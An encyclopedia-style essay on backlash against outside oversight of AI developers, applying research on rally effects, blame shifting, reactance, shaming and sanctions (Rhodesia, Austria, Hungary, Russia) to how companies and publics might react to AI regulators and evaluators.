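# Backlash against outside oversight of AI developers and users

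## Outside intervention in AI and the kinds of backlash it can meet

Governments, international bodies and private specialists now test, audit and regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and those companies do not always welcome it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for AI regulation at a congressional hearing in 2023. He reversed that position before a Senate committee in May 2025 and saw no need for regulation, according to *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The commentary also cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US adults had concerns about AI. Commentators use "backlash" for both developers' resistance to oversight and the public's unease about AI, although public unease adds to the pressure for the oversight that developers resist.

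An outside intervention is an inspection, restriction, demand or penalty that a body imposes on a country, company or product it is not part of. Backlash is a shift in attitudes or behaviour, against the intervener or in favour of the target, that the intervention causes. This causal link is hard to establish. Altman's change of position does not qualify as backlash on this evidence, because the hearings were two years apart and between them President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. Federal oversight was therefore already shrinking when Altman stopped asking for it.

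Scholars disagree about what "backlash" means. Speyer complains in *Backlash* that this dispute weakens the term as a tool of analysis. AJPS's *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), a summary from the American Journal of Political Science, defines backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift of opinion against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo. Zürn and Alter's *Conceptualising backlash politics* (2020) defines it as a kind of political movement that seeks to return to an earlier state of affairs, uses extraordinary tactics, and has entered mainstream debate. A campaign to abolish an AI regulator might meet this definition without changing any voter's mind. The wider definition above also covers small and brief shifts, which an overseer may well care about. Every claim that uses it therefore has to state size and duration, because a two-point dip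 in trust that lasts a week is a different problem from ten years of refused inspections.

### Who intervenes, and who reacts

Whether an overseer counts as "outside" depends on whether the target is a country or a company. A foreign government or an international body is outside the developer's country. The developer's own government is outside only the company, so a US citizen may think of a US regulator as "ours" while the firm regards it as an intruder. A private evaluator, a non-profit or business that tests AI systems for danger, is also outside the company, but it usually works there by agreement and cannot fine anyone. An explanation for backlash against one of these overseers may not apply to the others. For example, national feeling may explain hostility to a foreign inspector but not to a local one.

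Oversight body is the general name for an organisation that tests, audits or regulates AI developers.

- A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, applies binding rules and can demand information or impose penalties.
- A public testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examines AI models for dangerous abilities and advises government on what it finds.
- A private evaluator, such as the US non-profit METR, runs tests of a similar kind on terms that it negotiates with the developer.
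- An auditor checks whether a company has kept to the law or to its own published safety commitments.
- An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside an AI company.
- An international body mostly brings governments together to compare evidence and draft common standards.

The people who react also differ in what they know and what they can do. Companies and their staff deal with the overseer directly, and they can cooperate, sue, lobby or withhold access. They may disagree among themselves; an engineer who wants stricter testing may welcome an inspection that the chief executive is fighting. Users notice when a product changes or disappears, whoever ordered it, as with the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic. Most of the wider public never meets an evaluator and learns about the intervention from the news, but it votes and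 answers pollsters. A finding about one of these groups is weak evidence about the other two, so a poll of voters cannot establish how a laboratory's researchers will treat an inspector.

### Three ways for pressure to help its target

The rally effect is a rise in public support for a leader or government when the country faces an outside threat. The idea goes back to the political scientist John Mueller's *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). Between 1945 and January 1969, the Gallup Poll had asked Americans some 300 times whether they approved of the president's handling of his job. Mueller tried to explain the changes in approval with multiple regression, which estimates the separate contributions of several factors, in this case the president's time in office, major international events, economic slump and war. John F. Kennedy reached his highest approval just after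 the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Mueller attributed part of that approval to Kennedy being new in office and not yet having had time to disappoint many people, rather than to the rally effect.

Mueller counted an event as a rally point only if it was international, involved the United States and the president directly, and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) quotes these conditions from his 1973 book, where he restated them. Approval rose after bad events about as much as after good ones. Richard Brody later checked Mueller's list of triggers against four more presidencies. He found that rallies followed more than three-quarters of 45 sudden military interventions, major diplomatic actions and dramatic technological developments. After summits with the Soviet Union and big developments in wars already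 under way, approval was as likely to fall as to rise.

The largest rally in presidential approval on record at the time of Hetherington and Nelson's study followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% on 10 September to 86% five days later and 90% on 22 September. The rally also lasted unusually long. His approval was still 68% in November 2002, whereas after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1991 Gulf War, presidential approval fell back nearly to its earlier level within six to eight months.

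Much of this may not apply to AI. A slow technical audit of a chatbot meets almost none of Mueller's conditions, though a foreign government's sudden ban on a country's leading AI company might. Hetherington and Nelson trace the effect to the US president's double role as head of government and symbol of the nation, and no technology company's chief executive has a comparable role. If the public did rally around a developer, it would probably be because a national government had taken up the company's cause.

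Blame shifting is an accused party's attempt to turn attention from its own conduct to the accuser's right to interfere. *Playing the Blame Game on Brussels*, by Schlipphak and Treib, argues that the European Union invites this when it intervenes against a member government to protect the Union's core values. The accused government calls the intervention illegitimate meddling in domestic affairs, describes it as a threat from outside, and presents itself as the only protection. Support may then grow for the politicians the EU meant to weaken. An AI company could similarly respond to a finding that its model is unsafe by attacking the evaluator's motives. Some accusers do lack jurisdiction, so challenging an accuser's authority is blame shifting only when it replaces an answer to the charge.

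Individuals can show reactance, the urge to resist a demand because it threatens their freedom to choose, whatever the demand contains. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes it as a causal chain in which a person believes she is free to do something, something else makes that freedom harder to exercise, and the threat motivates her to win it back. She may do the forbidden thing anyway or argue against the message. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* also lists disparaging whoever made the threat as a possible outcome, and this is the response of most concern to an overseer. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015), a review of later research, also covers vicarious reactance, in which people react against a threat to someone else's freedom. This could lead a member of the public to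 take a company's side without using its products.

Brehm held that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects, a weakness that matters for everything built on the theory. Later researchers have tried to measure it through anger and the counter-arguments that people write down. *Mapping & Measuring Psychological Reactance*, a research hub at LMU in Munich, calls reactance the "go-to explanation for backlash behavior" in communication science. Such a popular explanation deserves some suspicion, because researchers can use it to explain nearly any refusal after the fact.

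### Objecting to the rule, to the rule-maker, or to AI

Much resistance to oversight is an objection to the content of a measure rather than to the overseer. A developer may oppose a safety test because it would delay a product by three months, and would oppose it just as much if its own engineers had proposed it. Swiss figures in *When Visual Communication Backfires* show how much content alone can affect people's willingness to act, which falls as the sacrifice grows: 81% of residents would pay higher prices for local and seasonal products to help the climate, while 43% would accept a smaller home and only 40% would give up their car.

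A developer may also object to who makes a rule rather than to what the rule requires. It would accept a test from its own government, for example, but refuse the identical test from a foreign one. Researchers can isolate this reaction by holding the rule fixed and changing only who imposes it, and the resulting difference is called the source effect. An overseer can respond to an objection about content by amending the rule, but amendments will achieve little when the objection is to the source, and someone else may have to make the same demand. Real disputes mix the two, and a company that objects to a rule's content has a strong incentive to present its objection as a defense of sovereignty.

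A third kind of backlash is hostility to AI itself, which often helps the overseer. The Brookings commentary uses "AI backlash" to mean a backlash against the technology and its owners, and it forecasts more regulation as a result. It bases this on the history of cars, television and the internet, whose advocates promised wide benefits before problems accumulated and the public called on government to step in. It adds that voters of both US parties have doubts about new technologies. This evidence is fairly thin, because the commentary doesn't test its reading of history against cases where alarm faded. A poll respondent who has "concerns about AI" has also not endorsed any particular regulator, and may distrust the government's own use of AI. One of the commentary's examples of public anger is the deployment of AI across US federal agencies by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.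 Still, a poll that shows AI losing popularity doesn't show that people resent its overseers, and it may mean that they want more oversight.

### What would count as evidence of backlash

Opinion moves all the time for reasons unrelated to any intervention, so a before-and-after figure is not enough. Suppose that support for an AI company rises from 50% to 58% in a country where foreign inspectors have arrived, and from 50% to 55% over the same months in a similar country where they have not. The estimate is then

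$$(58-50)-(55-50)=3 \text{ percentage points},$$

and not eight. Even those three points depend on an assumption, that support would have moved alike in the two countries without the inspectors.

A survey experiment avoids that assumption by creating its own comparison group. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read, for example, that either a foreign or a domestic agency has accused a company of hiding safety failures, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the researchers can attribute an average difference in the answers to the text. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, respondents choose between two proposals for AI inspection whose inspector, penalty, cost and degree of access all vary at random. After many such choices, researchers can estimate how much a single feature, such as a foreign inspector in place of a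 domestic one, changes the chance that people pick a proposal. The estimate is an average over the other features included, so it can change if researchers include different ones. A larger limit of both methods is that they record what people say about an invented case within minutes of reading it, rather than how a company behaves over a year with an inspector in the building.

Field evidence is more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, Mazis (1975) studied a ban on phosphate detergents that took effect in Miami on 1 January 1972. Seven to nine weeks later, he compared 76 women there with 45 in Tampa, which had no ban. The Miami women rated phosphate detergents more highly on all seven qualities in the questionnaire, including stain removal (8.00 against 6.96 on an 11-point scale). They were also less supportive of legal restrictions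 on such products, though on average they still agreed with them. If this was reactance, it weakened support for the law without turning it into opposition.

This may not have been reactance. Mazis had no measurements from before the ban, so the cities may have differed all along, and he concedes that using a worse detergent for a while could make the old one look better. His comparison within Miami is stronger. One leading manufacturer quickly sold phosphate-free versions of all its detergents under the old names, while several others took some months to do so. Whether a woman had to change brands therefore depended on the companies' decisions rather than her own attitudes. Of those who had to change, 71% thought that phosphate-free detergent cost more to use, compared with 30% of those who could keep their brand. But distrust of an unfamiliar brand could also produce this gap. The most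 conspicuous resisters in Miami were households that smuggled in phosphate detergent from neighbouring counties or had hoarded it before the ban. Mazis drew no conclusions about reactance from them because they may already have been devoted to phosphates.

Loud protest is flawed evidence for the same reason. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, commentators on both left and right expected a lasting surge of anti-gay feeling if the Court moved too fast, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg publicly voiced the same worry. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, found no sign of this surge in online survey experiments, even among Evangelical Christians. They had also surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, weeks before the Court issued two rulings in favour of gay rights on 26 June, which gave them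 a baseline (UCI News, *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*). The press had nevertheless described a strong backlash. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) explains the mismatch, as its title suggests, by arguing that political leaders and organised groups mobilised the opposition, which did not require the wider public to change its mind. The rulings came from the country's own court, so they cannot show how people respond to orders from abroad.

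## Why outside pressure might strengthen its target, and why it might not

Researchers who study orders from abroad disagree about how people in the target country respond to them. In the backfire account, pressure gives an accused government an outside enemy, which makes it more popular. In the consent account, pressure informs citizens and encourages the government's opponents, and people accept the pressure if they think the outsider has acted fairly. Nearly all of this work concerns states. An AI company has customers and staff rather than voters, so the arguments only partly apply to developers.

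### From accusation to support

In the blame shifting that Schlipphak and Treib describe, the EU accuses a government, which calls the accusation interference and poses as the nation's protector. The government's support then rises, and support for the EU may fall sharply at the same time.

A government in trouble may find it safer to blame a foreign body than the domestic opposition. The opposition is out of power, so blaming it is hard to believe and makes the government look weak. Most citizens know little about a foreign body and cannot easily check what their leaders say about it. Leaders can also accuse outsiders of ignorance. Polish and Hungarian politicians have claimed that the EU did not understand their countries' conceptions of democracy and was imposing alien values on them. By responding this way, they also deny that there was a problem in the first place.

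Outside pressure can strengthen its target just as much when the accusation is true. An enforcer would normally answer resistance by collecting better evidence, but that won't help if the public is arguing about the enforcer's right to collect it.

Its weakness is that all three transitions have to happen. If each occurred in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, the whole sequence would finish in only about a third of cases (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The first transition may fail more often than expected. *How European integration affects blame games in national politics* (2020), an article on a London School of Economics blog, argues that national governments often prefer to "duck and cover" behind the complexity of EU policymaking. If they joined the opposition in blaming Brussels, somebody might ask who had agreed to the EU's decisions. The article is about policies that EU bodies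 carry out, such as border control, and a government singled out by the EU for punishment has less reason to keep quiet. Still, an AI company that had helped write a safety standard would face the same awkward question if it attacked the standard after failing it.

The domestic opposition can unintentionally add to this effect. In *The domestic politics of EU rule of law protection*, Blauberger and Wonka explain that opposition parties in Hungary and Poland may want the EU to restrain the government, but risk seeming to betray the country's interests if they say so. If they keep quiet, voters hear only the government's version. An engineer who thinks an outside evaluator is right about her employer's model faces a similar choice about whether to speak up, though she risks her job rather than an election.

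### What happened in Austria and Hungary

In February 2000 the right-wing populist Freedom Party (FPÖ) joined an Austrian coalition government led by the Christian Democrat Wolfgang Schüssel. The other 14 EU members suspended bilateral political contacts with it and stopped supporting Austrian candidates for international posts. Because they objected to who was in the government before it had done anything, its defenders could easily present the measures as an insult to Austrian voters. In September three independent experts reported that the measures had stirred up nationalist feeling and would become counterproductive if they continued. The 14 governments lifted them within days.

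Austria's next election only partly fits the chain. Schüssel, who had spent much of 2000 defending the country against the measures, saw his People's Party rise from 27% of the vote in 1999 to 42% in November 2002. The FPÖ, whose presence in government had prompted the measures, fell from 27% to 10%, but an internal quarrel had badly divided the party a few weeks before the 2002 campaign. Because so much else happened between the measures and the election, the result is weak evidence about their effect in either direction.

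The Hungarian dispute lasted much longer. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used them to pass a new media law and a new constitution. In January 2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began legal proceedings over the independence of the central bank and the data protection authority and over a rule that forced judges to retire early. Two months later Orbán told a large crowd in Budapest that Hungary would not live as a colony. The speech fits the blame-shifting chain almost exactly, but the expected rise in support is harder to find. The Fidesz alliance's share of the list vote fell from about 53% in 2010 to 45% in 2014, although it kept its two-thirds majority under new electoral rules.

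Schlipphak and Treib illustrate their argument with two cases, which show that accused governments do answer in this way and that a government can survive outside pressure. Two cases cannot establish how often pressure backfires, especially since a study of backlash is unlikely to pick a country where a quiet warning worked. There is no comparison country, so it is unclear whether Fidesz would have done better or worse in 2014 if the Commission had left it alone. A government that has reshaped the media and the electoral rules also has other ways to stay in power. Schlipphak and Treib nevertheless conclude that the EU should be very cautious about such interventions, and they propose an independent watchdog that a country's own citizens could appeal to.

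### Hardship and unity in Rhodesia

The backfire account predates the EU's disputes. On 11 November 1965, the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain to avoid handing power to the black majority. Britain imposed economic sanctions, and the United Nations later made sanctions mandatory. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung visited about two months after the declaration and interviewed Rhodesian citizens, mostly businessmen. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), he attacked what he called the naive theory of sanctions, in which economic hardship splits a country politically and the government gives way. He thought hardship could unite a country at first, and the split might come much later or never.

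In Galtung's theory, an attack unites a group only if its members see it as aimed at all of them rather than at a few leaders, feel little attachment to the attacker, and believe in their own goals enough to reject the alternatives. Shops in Salisbury, the Rhodesian capital, displayed posters of determined-looking Rhodesians in uniform tightening their belts. Many newspapers printed a photograph of Prime Minister Ian Smith on a bicycle, though he kept his car. Galtung observed that a government under attack can gain politically from conspicuous sacrifice and from a show of normality.

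Sanctions may also have changed who mattered inside the country. Observers put the white opposition at around 20,000 people, mainly in the press, banking, industry, law and teaching, although Galtung knew of no solid data for this. They lost prestige to the farmers, who would keep everyone fed in a crisis and were more likely to favour strict racial separation. The opposition also had no good way to find out how large it was. Galtung called this confusion about where the majority stands "pluralistic ignorance", and pointed out that people have little incentive to act when they don't know that others agree with them.

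His own footnotes contain a simpler explanation for Rhodesia's resistance, which is that the sanctions leaked. He cites calculations by Peter Wallensteen in which export sanctions were 70% effective for West Germany, 60% for France, 45% for the United States, 30% for Zambia, and 0% for South Africa, Malawi, the Congo and the Portuguese territories. Oil supplied only 27% of Rhodesia's energy, and petrol came in by road from South Africa and Mozambique. Hawkins (1967), in *The Rhodesian economy under sanctions*, judged that the economy was beginning to grow again after 12 months of voluntary and eight months of mandatory sanctions. His paper came from Rhodesia's own economic society, so he was not a detached observer. But if he was right, the episode is a poor test of how hardship affects loyalty, because there was too little hardship.

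Galtung's interviews are also limited because white people were only about one in twenty of Rhodesia's population. Any unity he saw among them does not represent the opinion of the black majority, whom the sanctions were supposed to help. White rule ended after talks in London in 1979. Guerrilla war had done much to push the government to negotiate, and historians still disagree about how much sanctions contributed. The outcome does not refute Galtung, who had allowed for a late collapse, but his theory is difficult to test because it is consistent with collapse at any time or never.

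Galtung later applied the same reasoning to Yugoslavia. In *Economic sanctions* (Galtung, 2006), first written in 1993, he claimed that UN sanctions had united Serbs where Slobodan Milošević's regime might have failed to. He wrote that even the democratic opposition, which fiercely disagreed with the regime about violence, agreed that the sanctions were unjust. He based this on observation and conversations in the region, so it is useful mainly as a description of what the regime's opponents were saying.

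Later data partly justify Galtung's pessimism about sanctions. Gerald Schneider compared the effectiveness of sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and concluded that their limited success during the Cold War may partly explain that pessimism. He also found support for Galtung's hypothesis that coercion by multilateral organisations works better than coercion by one country. However, success in this literature generally means that the target gave way, and a government can give way while becoming more popular at home. Schneider and Gleditsch (2026) note in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Galtung's work, that he remains highly cited and controversial.

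### Freedom, honour and status

Psychological explanations of backfire, unlike blame shifting, don't require a leader who tells people that the outsider is the enemy. Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman, in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), apply reactance to international threats. A country told to comply or suffer may refuse in order to recover its freedom to decide, even when complying would do it less harm. On this view, the threat itself causes part of the resistance, so a heavier threat can produce more resistance.

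Two ideas in Jack Brehm's original theory make this more plausible for whole countries or companies. The first is that people can react against losing a freedom they did not particularly want, which *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, includes among the theory's foundations. The second is that a small demand can imply larger ones to come. A developer might object to a demand for one week of outside testing, even if it would happily have arranged the same testing itself, because it expects the inspectors to return each year and ask for more.

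Applying findings about individuals to nations still requires a large inference, and even the findings about individuals are inconsistent. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in all, partly because earlier studies had produced conflicting results about how reactance affects persuasion. Someone who resents a leaflet about smoking is defending her own choice, but when a foreign government threatens her country's steel industry, she has no decision to make, so she has to feel the country's loss of freedom as her own before reactance can begin.

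Pressure might also strengthen resistance by putting honour at stake. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, argue that people often see threats and violence as tests of resolve. A country that backed down would then lose its honour and its reputation for standing firm, so an attack that should have made resistance less attractive makes it more so. They call this provocation and distinguish it from three other explanations, using the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as an example. Americans might already have been willing to fight, they might have learned something new about Japan's ambitions from the attack, or they might have wanted to justify losses they had already suffered, as they would after any destructive accident.

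To tell these apart, the researchers gave Americans different stories about US and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. After reading about an attack that killed a US pilot, 64% were willing to use military force, compared with 40% of those who read about no death. In another version, two planes flying dangerously close either collided by chance or just missed each other. The collision made respondents want a stronger response, although it did not change their beliefs about China's military intentions. When the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, their resolve did not rise. This is good evidence that harm in a confrontation provokes people in a way that loss alone does not.

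Evidence from violent attacks is a much weaker guide to the effects of oversight. Dafoe and his co-authors suspect that deaths are central to provocation, and fines and demands for test results do not cause deaths. They also suggest that people rally behind a leader only if the leader defends the group's honour. A leader who gives in quickly might therefore gain no support from an outside attack.

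Criticism can hurt people in a related way even when there is no threat behind it. Human rights organisations "shame" governments by publicising their abuses, hoping embarrassment will make them stop. Jack Snyder, in *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2020), warns that people may hear such criticism as an attack on their group's status relative to other groups. They respond with anger and resentment, and local leaders who benefit from the criticised practice can organise those feelings into a movement to defend it. A practice that few people cared about may then become a symbol of national identity.

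Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between critic and target. The target takes an ally's criticism seriously because it values the relationship and because the ally has something to lose by speaking. A rival has nothing to lose, and its criticism is easy to dismiss as hostility. But governments are more eager to shame rivals than friends, so they tend to use shaming where it is least likely to work. By this reasoning, many Americans would dismiss a Chinese agency's warning about an American AI model even if it was correct, but might listen to the same warning from Britain.

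### How pressure can win consent

Supporters of outside pressure argue that it can tell citizens what they don't know. A government that controls the press can hide its misconduct, and an outside investigation may be the first reliable account the public receives. This argument also has some force for AI, because ordinary users cannot test a model for dangerous abilities. But people still have to believe the investigator, and the blame-shifting chain is an attempt to prevent that.

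Pressure can also help people who already oppose the government but don't know how many others do. Julia Grauvogel, Amanda Licht and Christian von Soest, in *Sanctions and Signals* (2017), treat a threat of sanctions as a public signal to would-be protesters that powerful outsiders share their complaint. If Galtung was right that opponents in Rhodesia stayed silent partly because they didn't know how many others there were, such a signal addresses that problem. But everyone else receives the signal too, including the government's supporters, and Sebastian Hellmeier (2021) found that sanctions and threats of sanctions can bring those supporters into the streets.

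Sometimes a target's domestic opponents ask for the outside pressure themselves. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink call this the "boomerang" pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). When a government refuses to listen to a group of its own citizens, the group takes its evidence to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on it. Argentina's human rights groups did this under the military dictatorship of the late 1970s, when they had no hope of justice at home. An AI company's employees could do something similar by taking a safety warning to a regulator after managers ignored it. The regulator would then have allies inside the company, and the company would find it harder to claim that outsiders had invented the problem.

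Even then, the outsider may meet some resentment. Galtung expected that Norwegians would be "most surprised and indignant" if the Sámi, an indigenous minority, persuaded other nations to boycott Norway over discrimination. A complaint from within helps only if the majority sees the complainers as part of "us", and managers may find it easy to portray an employee who calls in a regulator as a traitor.

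Pressure can work without persuading anyone if the penalties for misconduct are severe enough. A government that resents a fine may still change its law to avoid another. Delay weakens this effect, as Galtung's figures for Norway show. Norway banned trade with Rhodesia but exempted goods under contract before 27 November 1965. Trade between the countries rose quickly after Rhodesia's declaration of independence and began a steady decline only in the summer of 1966. Galtung compared this to rewarding a child for misbehaving at breakfast and punishing it in the afternoon.

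Threats of punishment also lose their force if the target expects to be punished whatever it does. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calculates that strong states get their way only about a third of the time when they coerce others, and argues that targets often refuse because they fear punishment even if they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes this problem worse, because a powerful state's threats are easier to believe than its promises of restraint, so it needs a reputation for keeping those promises.

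Fear of being punished regardless of behavior is a serious rival to reactance as an explanation for defiance. A target with this fear should become more cooperative once it receives a promise it can believe, whereas a target that resents losing its freedom may keep resisting. The remedies also differ. If a company hides test results because it expects a regulator to use them against it however it behaves, it needs a credible limit on penalties, and softer language from the regulator would not solve its problem.

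The strongest argument for consent comes from research on policing and courts. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with legal authorities, then interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of getting caught. Their view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly, and people could accept a decision even when they lost the case. Fair treatment included letting people tell their side, applying rules neutrally and showing them respect.

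If this carries over to outside intervention, an overseer can reduce backlash by changing its own conduct. For example, it could publish its criteria before testing a model and give the developer a chance to answer a finding before announcing it. The Austrian measures look bad by this standard, since the 14 governments punished a new coalition before it had acted and without a hearing. But Tyler's respondents were describing their own police and courts, whose right to exist few of them would have questioned. He also relied on their own reports of how law-abiding they were. Fair procedure may increase support for an authority people already accept but do little for a foreign one they think has no authority.

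### Enforcing the rules despite the risk

Some scholars accept that EU action may provoke a backlash but still want the EU to act. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen has argued that the greatest threats to democracy in Europe now come from national governments rather than from the EU. In his view, doing nothing supports the governments that break EU rules, because EU money helps to fund them and free movement lets dissatisfied citizens leave instead of voting against them. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has proposed that the Commission combine many separate breaches into one case, so that a court can judge the whole pattern. Other member states are also affected, because a government that has dismantled its courts still votes on laws that bind them, and their judges must recognise its courts' decisions.

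Another reason to act is that pressure may have aims besides changing the target's behaviour. Nossal (1989) traces this idea through Galtung's work. In 1959 Galtung called action "expressive" when it released the tension of a conflict, with a settlement of secondary importance. By 1967 he was using the term for sanctions that clearly signal disapproval. Such a signal may deter other governments even if it strengthens the one that receives it, just as a fine on one AI company may make its competitors more careful.

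If these arguments are right, evidence of backlash does not by itself show that an intervention was a mistake. Suppose an intervention gives an accused government three extra points in the polls but also saves an independent court. Someone who cares mainly about the next election may call it a failure, while Scheppele might well consider it worthwhile. The backfire account makes a case against intervention only if the backlash outweighs both the good the intervention does and the harm of leaving the target alone. Two elections in Austria and Hungary are not enough evidence to determine whether it does.

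### Questions that divide the two accounts

The most basic disagreement is about whether the public rallies at all. The answer may depend on timing. Galtung expected unity to come first and division perhaps much later, so surveys in the first month and the fifth year could support opposite conclusions about the same sanctions. The answer may also depend on what researchers measure, because citizens may reject a penalty against their country without thinking any better of the government that incurred it.

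If people do rally, the explanations differ over whether a leader has to prompt them and whether it matters who makes the accusation.

| Explanation | Does a leader have to prompt people? | Does the accuser's identity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame shifting | Yes, the accused must attack the outsider's right to interfere | Yes, because an outsider is easier to blame |
| Reactance | No, the threat to freedom is enough | Less, since anyone can threaten a freedom |
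| Honour and reputation | No, though support may depend on how the leader responds | Yes, because people must see a confrontation with an opponent |
| Shaming and status | Not at first, but leaders can turn resentment into a movement | Yes, and rivals do worse than allies |
| Procedural fairness | No, people judge how the authority treats them | Less than its conduct does |

A survey experiment can test whether leaders are needed to produce opposition to a penalty by describing the same accusation to all respondents but showing the government's reply to only half. If opposition is equally strong in both halves, leaders are not needed to produce it. The result is harder to interpret in countries whose leaders have given the same reply for years, because respondents there may think of it without being shown it.

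The effect of the accuser's identity is harder to study because a foreign government differs from a group of local citizens in nationality, motives and power to punish. Schlipphak and Treib would expect a domestic complaint to leave the government with less to attack. Terman's argument suggests that a complaint from a friendly foreign government might do nearly as well, and Tyler's suggests that people might accept even an unfamiliar body if it treated them fairly. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary who makes the accusation and how the accused replies, and check whether the reply loses its effect when the accuser changes.

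## What surveys and experiments show about rallying against foreign pressure

Foreign pressure can lead people to think better of their own leader, become more attached to the policy that the outsider objects to, or dislike the outsider. These reactions are easy to confuse, but they need not go together. A Russian can resent American sanctions and still believe that Vladimir Putin manages the economy badly. Strictly speaking, only increased support for the leader or the government is a rally effect, but some researchers use the term more widely. Seitz and Zazzaro (2019), in *Sanctions and Public Opinion*, also count a shift towards the political system that the government favours, even if people think no more highly of those in office.

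An overseer has good reason to distinguish between these reactions. It can do its work while people dislike it, but it has a harder problem if its demands make the public more attached to the practice it wants to stop.

Few researchers have tested for rally effects in the countries that sanctions target, according to Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), who work on Iran. Sanctions often fall on places like North Korea, where nobody can run a trustworthy poll. Much of what we know therefore comes from a few countries, such as Russia and China, where pollsters can still ask people about foreign pressure.

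### Russia and the annexation of Crimea

On 28 February 2014, pro-Russian gunmen seized key buildings in Crimea, a region of Ukraine. The United States imposed its first sanctions on 6 March, and Russia formally annexed Crimea about two weeks later. Approval of Russia's leaders rose sharply and stayed high for more than four years. Many observers attributed this to the sanctions, including Anthony Scaramucci, an adviser to President Trump, who thought they had "probably galvanized the nation with the nation's President".

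Frye (2019), in *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia*, explains that the approval ratings cannot show whether a rise in March 2014 was due to the annexation of Crimea or the sanctions, because the two happened at almost the same time. Comparing Russia with a similar country that was not sanctioned would not help, because that country would not have annexed territory either.

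The same problem arises in countries other than Russia. Governments attract sanctions by seizing territory, developing nuclear weapons or repressing minorities, and such acts are often popular at home. Approval may then rise because of the act rather than the sanctions. Research on AI oversight could go wrong in the same way. If a company gained users in the month a regulator fined it, the new users might have come for the product feature that led to the fine.

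In *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (2017), Frye tried to separate the two causes with survey experiments. He surveyed nationally representative samples of 2,000 Russians in November 2016 and 1,600 in January 2017, asking them to rate their support for the Russian leadership from 1 to 5. He first reminded some of them, chosen at random, about the sanctions.

| Reminder before the question | Mean support, November 2016 | Mean support, January 2017 |
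|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| US sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| EU sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| US sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

Reminders of the sanctions made no statistically significant difference to support for the leadership in either survey. Adding Crimea to the reminder significantly increased support, which was 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale than among people who heard no reminder, and 0.24 points higher than among those reminded only of the sanctions. (Frye calls the larger gap "36 percentage points", but it is about 9% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top.) He concludes that Russians were rallying because of the annexation.

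The January result is less precise than this conclusion suggests. The difference of 0.12 between the first two groups had a p-value of 0.24, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.32, so the January survey on its own is compatible with a rally almost as large as the Crimea effect. The November survey makes that much less likely, because the same reminder moved support by 0.12 in the opposite direction.

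A more serious limitation is that the sanctions were more than two years old by late 2016. Reminding people of them cannot recreate the first weeks of a confrontation, when the rally should be largest under Mueller's theory. Frye also describes no group that heard about Crimea without the sanctions, so some of the 0.24 points may reflect anger that foreigners had punished Russia for something popular. That would be closer to a rally against pressure than he allows.

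The sanctions were also narrow, targeting firms and individuals involved in the annexation or in the conflict in eastern Ukraine, so they had little direct effect on most Russians. Frye suggests that this made it harder for the Kremlin to use them to mobilise the public. His results may not apply to measures that cause widespread shortages.

The averages also hide differences between groups. Respondents who already doubted Putin, or who had suffered economically in the previous year, supported the government less after hearing about the sanctions. When Frye reminded people of Russia's poor economic performance since 2014, support fell sharply among most groups, including Putin's supporters. This is a problem for the blame-shifting account, because the Kremlin controlled state media and had spent two years blaming sanctions for slow growth. On the other side, Seitz and Zazzaro cite Anastasia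 Kazun (2016), who credits Russian media with raising Putin's popularity by playing down the effects of the sanctions. But that rise also followed the annexation, so it is open to the same objection as the approval ratings.

### Leaders under pressure elsewhere

In other countries, the evidence on support for leaders is mixed. RezaeeDaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (2025) report that sanctions on Iran moved even moderate opponents towards supporting the government. According to Seitz and Zazzaro, Kobayashi and Katagiri (2018) found a rally in Japan during the territorial dispute with China over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands. But it occurred mostly among liberals, who became more supportive of Shinzo Abe's conservative government. A territorial dispute is also much closer than a trade restriction to the sudden international crisis Mueller described.

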